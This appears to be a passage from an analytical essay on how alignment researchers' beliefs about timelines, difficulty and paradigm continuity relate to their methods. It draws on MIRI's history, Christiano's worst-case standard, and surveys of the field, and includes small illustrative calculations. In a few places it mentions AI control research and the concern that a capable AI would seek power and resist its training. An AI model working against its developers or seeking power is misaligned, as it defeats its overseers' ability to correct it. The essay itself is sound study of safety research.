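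Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees that after some period a system would make "zero significant mistakes", and they considered a solution unsatisfactory if it relied on the AI never discovering some fact. About half of MIRI's research was therefore meant to assume paradigm continuity and meet something close to a worst-case standard. Paul Christiano also combines paradigm continuity with a near-worst-case standard, and MIRI credited him and Yudkowsky with many of the agenda's initial ideas. Classifying researchers by employer in 2016 would have put all of MIRI in the foundational camp.

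### Shorter timelines and a move away from machine learning

The next spring, senior staff at MIRI concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists some of their evidence, including more funding for AI and the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Within a few months, AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to beating the best, without any major new idea. MIRI took this as a sign that AGI needed fewer breakthroughs than it had assumed. The change in their views was moderate, and staff had not reached a consensus. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

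MIRI also said the new timelines affected its research priorities, because shorter timelines change which projects can pay off before AGI arrives and make AGI more likely to resemble present-day machine learning. This is the reasoning behind the common explanation, and it comes from the organization that best represents the foundational camp. It seems to favour expanding the machine learning agenda.

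Instead, MIRI reduced its work on that agenda the same year. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the agenda had proved less obviously tractable than MIRI's other research, and the researchers working on it had moved on to other projects. MIRI's progress ratings support the first reason. Most of the agenda came under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. On a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), MIRI had predicted a 3 for both in 2016, but later gave them 1 and 2. Research on logical uncertainty, part of the older agenda, got a 5. MIRI was rating its own work, and the new agenda was only a few months old, so the ratings are weak evidence of what was tractable, but better evidence of what MIRI believed when it made the decision.

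MIRI put much of its effort into new projects, which Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, describes in general terms in *2018 Update*. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce their errors. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable, though not necessarily as fast or easy to use, and that produced systems people could understand and align.

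Some features of this work suit shorter timelines. Soares wrote that "haste is essential", and the new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas the older research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI could therefore turn money into progress more quickly. But a replacement for gradient descent is further from current machine learning than the agenda MIRI was cutting back. If MIRI had simply been adapting its research to the AGI it expected, it would have moved closer to current machine learning.

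The order of events also makes it doubtful that shorter timelines caused the change. Benya Fallenstein started the predecessor of the new work around 2015, and Soares was considering some related ideas that year, both before the reassessment of timelines. In 2017, MIRI said it had already been moving towards its new priorities for various reasons. It could also afford more projects, since it raised about $5.8 million that year, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016. Shorter timelines may have sped up a change that MIRI would have made anyway.

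### Expecting one paradigm and working on another

MIRI's choice makes more sense given how difficult it expected alignment to be. Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like those of 2018 would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made current systems much more robust. He also thought developers could reach AGI without understanding it, because evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. If so, waiting for developers to need the theory would not work, since they might never need it.

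In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2017) said it chose what to work on by starting from a good long-run outcome and working backwards, asking how each step was most likely to come about, until it reached something people could do immediately. It thought humanity would need a stable period in which to make decisions about the long-term future, and would first have to end the immediate danger. It thought the most likely way to end that danger was with an aligned AGI that had only the capabilities needed for the task. The developers would have to understand what every important part of the system was doing, so they would have to choose an approach to AGI that made this possible. MIRI did not expect most approaches to let developers add alignment later without a delay of several years.

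This way of reasoning can favour a paradigm that the researcher considers unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that developers will build AGI with a new, more transparent method, and a 50% chance that things go well if they do. Suppose the chance that things go well with present methods is only 2%. The share of good outcomes that involve the new method is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

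A researcher who accepts these numbers is 90% sure that AGI will come from present methods, but has a good reason to work on the alternative. If the chance of success with present methods were 20%, the share would fall to about 22%. The forecast about paradigms is the same in both cases, and only the expected difficulty has changed. (The calculation leaves out how much one researcher could affect any of these numbers.)

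Christiano's 2016 argument has a similar structure. He recommended that even people who thought an early AGI unlikely prepare for one. He and MIRI concentrated on different unlikely cases. MIRI's researchers could have agreed with prosaic researchers about which methods developers would use, yet disagreed completely about which methods they would like developers to use. A survey that asks about paradigm continuity should therefore ask these two questions separately.

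Timelines had a clearer effect on MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results. Soares worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build AGI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic makes a calculation more trustworthy by tracking the largest error it could contain, but it doesn't make the calculation faster. Probability theory became part of the basis of machine learning. If alignment theory turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing it could bring AGI closer.

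That danger is smaller if AGI is already near, because other researchers would have little time to use the ideas. Soares wrote that many people at MIRI considered short timelines "at least plausible", but that there was significant disagreement, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. The possibility of long timelines was therefore one of several reasons he gave for secrecy. Another was that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about publication.

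### Giving up on a technical solution

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that Soares's main project had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. Soares said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was not sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave it up partly because the work was going too slowly, given when they expected AGI to arrive and how hard they expected alignment to be.

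Beliefs about timelines and difficulty clearly contributed to this decision, but MIRI did not report that either had changed that year. Three years of disappointing results had given it a much better estimate of how slowly its research was progressing. Whether a project finishes in time depends on that rate as well as on how much work and time remain.

If the common explanation is right, theorists who run out of time will switch to prosaic research. But MIRI's leaders said they were still pessimistic about most other proposals, and that their next projects were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. MIRI's older foundational research continued on a small scale. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, for example, were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all the available hypotheses may be false. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI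 did not try to expand it.

Not everyone at MIRI did foundational research even then. Hubinger worked there in 2020, and MIRI's list of his publications from that year includes a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as the leading prosaic ones. The five MIRI researchers who answered Bensinger's survey in 2021 may therefore have included people who worked on aligning machine learning systems. If so, their high risk estimates are better evidence of what people at MIRI believed than of what foundational researchers believed.

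MIRI's next change followed the release of ChatGPT. MIRI said in its 2024 update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. These staff already had short timelines, but some now thought it more plausible that people could build an AGI that could destroy the world with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median prediction was AGI in nine years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but one person predicted 52. If ten people answered, the mean without that prediction would be about 10.4 years.

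These timelines contradict the common explanation, at least for MIRI and Christiano. Christiano's 2022 forecast for transformative AI implies a median at least eight years later than MIRI's. The two forecasts are not fully comparable, because MIRI used a definition of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so Christiano might have given an earlier date by late 2023. But the difference is large, and it is in the opposite direction from the one the common explanation implies.

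MIRI had also become more confident in paradigm continuity, a belief that the explanation associates with prosaic research. MIRI responded by putting policy and public communication ahead of all research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to develop an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects.

MIRI gave two reasons for changing its method. It had less hope for a technical solution, and considered it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent extinction. It also had more hope for regulation, because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Until recently, MIRI had thought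 an international agreement so difficult that even a technical solution looked more promising. The change therefore came partly from a belief about politics rather than about timelines or alignment difficulty.

People at MIRI disagreed about what should follow. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, thought MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term was in research. She wanted more empirical work, and theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards. She expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within three years. She disagreed with them about what MIRI was good at and whom it could influence, as in the earlier example of people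 with the same beliefs but different skills.

By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had scaled back its alignment research ambitions and was hiring for communications and technical governance. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became the centre of its campaign. The title is a conditional statement about superintelligence with no date. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2100 could both agree with it, although they would probably disagree about how urgent a ban is. In October 2026, MIRI's recent publications included a memo on the Chinese government's willingness to cooperate on AI governance.

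Extreme pessimism about alignment has led MIRI away from both camps. In 2018, when its leaders already expected alignment to be very hard, Soares said that MIRI's comparative advantage was research, not outreach. Five years later, MIRI prioritized outreach over research, so high expected difficulty is compatible with either choice.

### Worst-case research without expecting the worst

Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center in 2021. He holds training algorithms to a worst-case standard even though he is much less pessimistic than MIRI.

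One reason for a strict standard is Christiano's argument, cited by Taylor and colleagues in MIRI's 2016 agenda, that alignment techniques have to keep working as systems become more intelligent. Otherwise a gap opens between what developers can do safely and what they can do efficiently, and developers who insist on safety fall behind. The argument assumes that AI will become more capable and that developers will compete, but not that misalignment is likely in any particular system.

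A small probability of failure can also add up. Suppose that a method has a 3% chance of failing on each new generation of AI, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure over ten generations is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

Someone who is 97% confident in each model could still want a better method, particularly if one failure might be irreversible. The 97% figure is invented, and real failures would probably not be independent, since successive models share much of their training.

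A worst-case standard also lets researchers work before anyone can say how likely a failure is. Researchers using an average-case standard have to know what training usually produces, which requires experiments on systems similar to the ones they worry about. Christiano can instead look for failure stories years before the dangerous system exists. His standard may therefore suit a researcher who is very unsure how training will turn out.

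Judging by his own estimates, Christiano doesn't seem to think that survival requires an algorithm with no plausible failure story. Suppose he put the risk of total failure at 20%, about the most that his 2021 estimates imply, and that all of this risk lies in cases where he finds no such algorithm. Even if his chance of finding one is 50%, the top of his 25–50% range, the risk without it is 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. He would then expect people to avoid total failure at least 60% of the time without such an algorithm. For MIRI's leaders, by contrast, the strict standard was also a forecast, because they expected systems that nobody understood thoroughly to go wrong.

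### The statements side by side

The table lists what MIRI and Christiano said at each stage. A blank cell means the statements used for that row contain no view.

| Group | Method | Stated timeline | Stated difficulty | View on paradigm continuity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Foundational theory | Useful whether AGI takes 10 years or 100 | Needs theory that capable AI might not need | | 2014 |
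| MIRI | Half foundational theory, half theory for machine learning | Agnostic | | Agnostic, but plausible enough to study | 2016 |
| MIRI | Foundational theory and exploratory projects | AGI before 2035 more likely than previously thought | May need a major research effort over several years | More likely than before | April 2017 |
| MIRI | Foundational theory and a search for an alternative to gradient descent | Disputed among staff, short timelines plausible | Systems like today's too opaque to align | Wants a different paradigm | 2018 |
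| MIRI | Looking for a new plan | | Progress too slow for the difficulty expected | | 2020 |
| MIRI | Policy and communication first, then research | Median of 9 years | Very unlikely that the field succeeds in time | AGI may need few or no new algorithms | 2023–24 |
| Christiano | Theory for machine learning, worst-case standard | 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | 25–50% chance of an algorithm with no plausible failure story | Reasonable chance, above 10% (stated in 2016) | 2021–22 |

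MIRI's timelines shortened over this period and its belief in paradigm continuity grew, yet it never moved to the experimental prosaic research that AI companies do. Its 2016 agenda came closest, but MIRI cut it back in the year its timelines shortened. Its belief that alignment is very hard changed much less. That belief can't explain why MIRI replaced one project with another, but it probably explains why MIRI kept rejecting methods that were popular elsewhere.

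## Field overviews that record both approach and expected difficulty

A few overviews cover many alignment research groups besides MIRI and Christiano. They record both how researchers work and how difficult a version of the problem those researchers seem to have in mind.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, summarized 24 groups and projects. Larsen wrote about 85% of the overview, mostly while training at MATS under John Wentworth. He and Lifland thought that much of the difference between approaches came from disagreements about how difficult alignment is and whether to automate alignment research or solve the problem directly. They also listed the choice between conceptual work (thinking about how to align powerful AI) and applied work (experimenting with AI systems) as an important difference, but they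 did not list timelines.

### Organizations in 2022

Larsen and Lifland sorted twelve groups by method.

| Mostly conceptual | Mixed | Mostly applied |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | DeepMind | OpenAI |
| John Wentworth | CHAI | Anthropic |
| Alignment Research Center | Team Shard, which studied how training gives a network its values | Redwood Research |
| | | Conjecture |
| | | Ought, which built an AI research assistant |
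| | | Encultured, which was making a video game for testing AI |

"Conceptual" is broader than "foundational", since it includes Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

The overview also grouped organizations by how hard they expected alignment to be, based on something like the median view of their leaders. Larsen and Lifland were willing to guess if they had any intuition about a group, and they asked readers to correct them. Victoria Krakovna corrected the entry for DeepMind's alignment team, putting it in the "fairly hard" category (a p(doom) of 10–50%) and the "mixed" category for method. Larsen edited the overview to match.

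According to Larsen and Lifland, MIRI thought alignment was really hard and Conjecture also thought it was hard. With Krakovna's correction, each column of the table contains at least one organization that expected alignment to be difficult. MIRI and DeepMind fit the common explanation, since the more conceptual group was also the more pessimistic. Conjecture, which the overview calls applied, is again an exception.

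These placements can't show much more than that, because they use p(doom) as a measure of difficulty and the categories are wide. Of the medians Bensinger reported in 2021, only MIRI's would fall outside "fairly hard".

A single label can also cover different kinds of work. Rohin Shah commented that Larsen and Lifland should treat DeepMind's projects as the work of particular people, not as the view of its safety team. MIRI is in the conceptual column, but its entry includes a prosaic project, a dataset of stories in which characters think aloud. MIRI hoped that a language model trained on these stories would reveal its own reasoning.

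### How the reviewers' beliefs affected their ratings

Larsen and Lifland, whose beliefs differed considerably, also gave their own opinions of the research, so the overview is an unplanned test of how beliefs affect people's views of a method.

| Belief | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until AGI | About 10 years | About 25–30 years |
| Chance that deep learning scales to AGI | About 95% | More than 80% |
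| Risk of existential catastrophe from AGI | About 70% | About 45% |

In line with the common explanation, Larsen's timelines made him doubt foundational research. He called MIRI's work on agency wonderful, but did not expect it to connect with the real world before AGI arrived. He gave infra-Bayesianism, another theory developed at MIRI, less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, and said he would be a lot more optimistic with more time.

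Larsen and Lifland's ratings of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, proposed, depended partly on whether AGI would use deep learning. In this approach, a person and an AI both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. Because the AI is uncertain about those preferences, it has a reason to defer to the person. Larsen thought the approach might make sense if AGI did not use deep learning, but nobody had explained how to make a deep learning system try to satisfy the person's preferences. Lifland also understood the approach to be mainly useful if deep learning did not scale.

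However, Larsen did not simply favour the quickest approaches, despite his short timelines. He thought Anthropic's training of language models to be helpful, honest and harmless did not address the core problems. He was much more enthusiastic about the Alignment Research Center's attempt to find out what an AI really believes, which is prosaic research held to a worst-case standard. He also wanted more people to work on infra-Bayesianism, because it seemed the most promising direction if alignment turned out to require a formal understanding of AI. He did not fall into either camp on the basis of his timelines and pessimism, because the first gave him reason to avoid slow theory and the second gave him reason to doubt easy fixes.

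Lifland expected AGI 15–20 years later than Larsen did, yet the two seldom disagreed about methods. Lifland added his own opinion on 14 topics, and only once did he give timelines as a reason for disagreeing. He was slightly more positive about Conjecture's research into how to study alignment, which Larsen thought would be more useful if AGI was far off. His doubts about Ought, where he used to work, did not depend on dates. Ought wanted developers to supervise an AI's reasoning process instead of only its results. For this to matter, the method would have to compete with ordinary training, produce much better aligned systems, and reach whoever built AGI. Lifland's rough estimates for these steps, each assuming the previous ones, were 10%, 3% and 1%:

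0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%

Two people are a very small sample, and these two worked on the overview together and were rating other people's research. But they published their timelines, risk estimates and views of specific methods in one place, which none of the surveys did for identifiable people.

### Labels for research agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) classifies research agendas instead of organizations. An agenda is a group of projects with similar methods or aims, and may involve several organizations. The review is the third in an annual series and covers work published in the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

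They added their best guess about each agenda's research approach and its "implied optimism", using a three-by-three grid by the researcher Richard Ngo. The approach labels include "engineering" and "cognitive". The optimism label, called the "target case", is the level of alignment difficulty at which the agenda is meant to be useful. It can be average, pessimistic or worst, which resembles the average-case and worst-case standards with "pessimistic" added between them.

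The review lists 74 agendas with published work, nine of them in its theory section. Those nine account for about 8% of the roughly 770 outputs listed. Arb did not publish these totals. They come from adding up its list and may count some outputs more than once. Even if every agenda had both labels, a comparison between theory and everything else would have only nine agendas on the theory side.

One of the nine aims to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically and predict when an unfamiliar input will cause extreme behaviour, which is prosaic rather than foundational research. Agent foundations is closer to MIRI's older work.

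A few agendas rest on doubts about whether the current AI paradigm will continue. Researchers working on "high-actuation spaces" worry that later AI may run on a different kind of computational system, and that methods for examining today's networks would then no longer work. They want a mathematical description of an AI's goals that would still apply. Steven Byrnes and others study how to align AI that learns as human brains do, through a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. People can support this research without expecting brain-like AGI. In 2022, Larsen gave it about a 30% chance but was very glad that some people were preparing for it.

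The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, gives the labels for individual agendas. *Inference-time: Steering* covers methods that change a model's internal activity or word choice without retraining it. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* covers filters and monitors that surround a model. *Weak-to-strong generalization* uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and *Pragmatic interpretability* applies simple interpretability tools to immediate safety problems. The table compares these four with control, which means precautions meant to hold even if a model is working against its developers.

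| Agenda | Approach | Target case |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Engineering | Average |
| Safeguards | Engineering | Average |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Engineering | Average |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Cognitive | No label |
| Control | No label | Worst |

The three agendas with both labels fit the expected pattern, in which prosaic work goes with moderate difficulty, but three examples are too few to establish that pattern across the field. Counting only agendas with both labels would also leave out control, one of the clearest exceptions, because it is missing a label.

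Control research is designed for AI systems like today's, so it is prosaic despite its worst-case label. It is also a fairly large agenda, for which the reviewers listed 22 outputs and estimated the equivalent of 5 to 50 full-time researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both listed under control and under the average-case agenda of shaping a model's character, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a portfolio that covers several levels of difficulty.

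Redwood Research is prominent in control research, but Larsen considered one of its earlier projects suitable for much easier conditions. In 2022, Redwood was trying to train a language model so reliably that it would never continue a story in a way that injured someone. Larsen thought this kind of training could solve alignment if alignment was pretty easy. If it was hard, he worried that even a failure rate of one in a trillion would be too high, because a capable AI would have reasons to seek power and would push against the training. Both this project and Redwood's control research were applied machine learning, so no one could have told from the method alone which level of difficulty each was meant for.

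### Guesses that build in a correlation

A target case describes where research would help and is not a forecast. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds on a description by Anthropic's Chris Olah, in which researchers make good outcomes more likely by addressing one scenario after another on Anthropic's difficulty scale. A field that worked through the scale in order would start with the easy levels even if everyone in it expected alignment to be hard.

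The reviewers also seem to have inferred some beliefs from methods. To explain how steering research could succeed, its entry lists about ten assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities, that models do not develop goals of their own, and that deceiving people without practice is difficult. The entry for inoculation prompting repeats the list word for word, although the method is quite different. Researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to behave badly in general from a small misdeed.

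Someone who studies inoculation prompting need not believe all of this. They may be worried about misalignment, which is what the method tries to prevent, and regard it as one precaution among many. The list makes more sense as a set of conditions under which such methods would be enough by themselves. Suppose someone gives each of ten assumptions a 90% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that all ten are true is only

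0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

That person is optimistic about every assumption but still expects the method to be insufficient.

If reviewers infer difficulty from method, their labels will show a correlation between the two even when none exists. Suppose there are 40 prosaic and 40 foundational agendas, and half of each are meant for the worst case. The reviewers know the target of half the agendas in each group. For the rest, they assume that prosaic work is for the average case and foundational work is for the worst case.

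| Method | Labelled average case | Labelled worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic | 30 | 10 |
| Foundational | 10 | 30 |

The true correlation between method and target case is zero, but the correlation between the labels is 0.5. Nobody knows how often Arb's reviewers relied on such assumptions, so it is impossible to correct for them.

Arb asked for expert advice and thanked dozens of people for feedback and other help with the 2025 edition, including Krakovna, Wentworth, Neel Nanda and Alex Turner, so researchers may have checked some of the labels. But a commenter from AE Studio reported that the 2025 review linked to three of the company's real outputs under titles that a language model had apparently made up. The reviewers told another commenter that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Readers can easily catch a false title by following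 the link, but to check a target case they would have to ask the researchers.

Some researchers have corrected these labels themselves. Alex Altair runs Dovetail, a small group that does foundational research on agency. In the comments on the 2024 edition, he objected that his work was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". He also said that, for most of the problems the reviewers had linked it to, his work was meant to improve understanding rather than provide a solution. People could then avoid or postpone the problems, or other research could solve them more effectively. The reviewers accepted his corrections.

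Altair's label fit the stereotype of the pessimistic theorist better than his own description did. Another researcher, who works on collective intelligence, objected to an optimistic label, saying the work was for every level of difficulty, "not just the optimistic one". A third, who was working on the foundations of game theory and wanted to be added to the list, did fit the stereotype, describing themselves as extremely pessimistic about alignment. Researchers who disagree with a label have more reason to comment than those who accept it, so these replies can't show how many labels are wrong. But both corrections moved an agenda away from an extreme, as you would expect if reviewers exaggerate how closely method and expected difficulty are linked.
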